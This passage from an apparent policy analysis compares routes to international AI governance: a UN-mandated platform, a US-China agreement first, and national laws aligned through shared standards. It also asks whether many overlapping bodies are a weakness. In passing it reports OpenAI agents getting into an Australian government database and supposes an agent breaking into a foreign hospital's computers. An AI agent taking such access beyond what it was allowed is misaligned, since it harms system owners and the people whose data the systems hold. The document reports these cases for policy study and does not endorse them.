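They propose a platform with a mandate from the General Assembly, built on the UN's digital technology office. It would coordinate bodies such as UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency, set standards and have some oversight power. States would gradually accept binding obligations through conventions. The UN's scientific panel would help classify risks, and the classification would determine who meets. Experts would handle routine risks, specialised organisations would join them for risks in their sectors, and national leaders would deal with the most serious risks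 if necessary.

The Hugging Face breach fits the first and third challenges well. No global mechanism existed for passing on a warning, and lawyers still disagree about which rules applied. The UN has made some progress on the second challenge through its panel, its Dialogue and its training centres. The Security Council meeting of September 2026 resembled the top level of the proposed system, but it came two months after the breach.

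The fourth challenge is the main problem for the proposal. Governments would probably accept binding obligations only after their rivalry had eased, so the platform depends on a solution to one of the problems it is meant to solve. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh blame the rivalry largely on export controls and "small cliques" that write exclusive rules, a view that is partly true but is also the Chinese government's position.

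They list a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents as one model for reporting. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a government that hides a reactor accident knows its neighbours can measure the radiation, but nobody outside a laboratory can measure a dangerous test result. Another of their models, the international scale for rating nuclear events, looks more useful. Two rival governments could adopt a similar scale for AI without trusting each other, and use it to determine which incidents are serious enough to report.

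### Agreement first among the countries with frontier developers

Another approach starts with the few countries where companies build frontier AI, above all the United States and China. Scholefield and colleagues report that many researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules because the harms of AI cross borders, competition can lead states to neglect safety, and the global supply chain for AI hardware means that checking compliance requires cooperation. The arguments about hardware and competition mostly concern the countries that build frontier models or make chips, so they support starting with a small group.

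There is modest evidence for this approach. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, whereas UN members had left incident sharing out of the Global Digital Compact. But more than two years passed between the Geneva talks and that agreement, and neither government has publicly said what would trigger an alert. A US-China agreement would also do little for victims in other countries unless it required the two governments to pass warnings on. Australia, for example, would not have been a party to such an agreement when OpenAI agents got into one of its government databases in 2026.

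Host governments also have their own interests to protect. The White House put American systems ahead of an ally's in September 2026, when it asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute. In the biological case, Washington would probably be even more reluctant to warn Beijing. A small agreement is still the most promising way to limit what developers build, because neither government is likely to restrain its own companies unless the other does the same.

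### National law first, with common standards

A third possibility is for countries to legislate separately and align their laws through shared definitions and technical standards. Legislators on both sides of the Atlantic have already copied the OECD's definition of AI, and Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. But the identical definition leaves all three states with the same gap for cases like the Hugging Face breach.

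Arnold and Llerena suggest that legislators could require reports on unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt, and ask developers for periodic reports on models they use only internally. They also suggest that governments could share what they learn. The AI Act lets the Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. Some American state laws, however, restrict what officials may pass on about companies' internal use of AI.

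National law has the best record of the three approaches, largely because the other two have not yet created any duties for developers. In 2026 it let the Commission demand answers from companies that had previously chosen what to hand over. But legal experts dispute how much of testing it covers, and Hardwareluxx noted in October that the Commission had not found a violation or imposed a sanction.

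The approach suits large markets much better than small ones. A developer will accept the Commission's questions to keep its European customers, but it could leave a small country that asked the same ones. Common technical standards would help such countries use other governments' test results. These standards would have to cover details such as prompts and scoring, as the institutes' pilot showed.

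### Whether many overlapping bodies are a weakness

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat the large number of separate bodies as a danger in itself, because rules diverge and rival groups stop sharing information. The Atlantic Council shares part of this concern and argues that governments, companies and researchers develop their own methods and cannot easily compare results. But instead of a central authority, it proposes a system modeled on the internet, where independent operators follow common standards and the failure of one does not bring down the rest. It favors improving coordination among existing bodies before creating new ones.

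Events since 2024 support keeping some overlap between the initiatives. The technical work continued at the institutes and in Bengio's report after the Paris summit shifted its focus away from safety. Britain and Singapore led much of the network's testing when the United States lost interest in it. If there had been only a single global body, no other body could have taken over its work, and an important member could have brought that work to a halt.

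Overlap also creates problems, many of them for small governments. A ministry with two AI specialists cannot follow the OECD, UNESCO, the UN Dialogue, the summits and a regional body at once, while the United States and China can send a delegation to each and favour the one that suits them. Companies can be similarly selective, pointing to a completed G7 questionnaire when asked about the promises they made at Seoul.

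Merging the existing bodies would not fill the largest gaps. Most of the duplication is in principles, and combining the six sets would produce one longer set that still lacks verification. In testing, duplication is useful because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes, as happened in the pilot.

Duplication does the most harm when initiatives define the same terms separately. The AI Act, the American state laws, the planned US–China channel and the scientists' proposed registry all need a definition of a serious incident. If their definitions differ, a test in which an AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's computers might be reportable under only one of the four.
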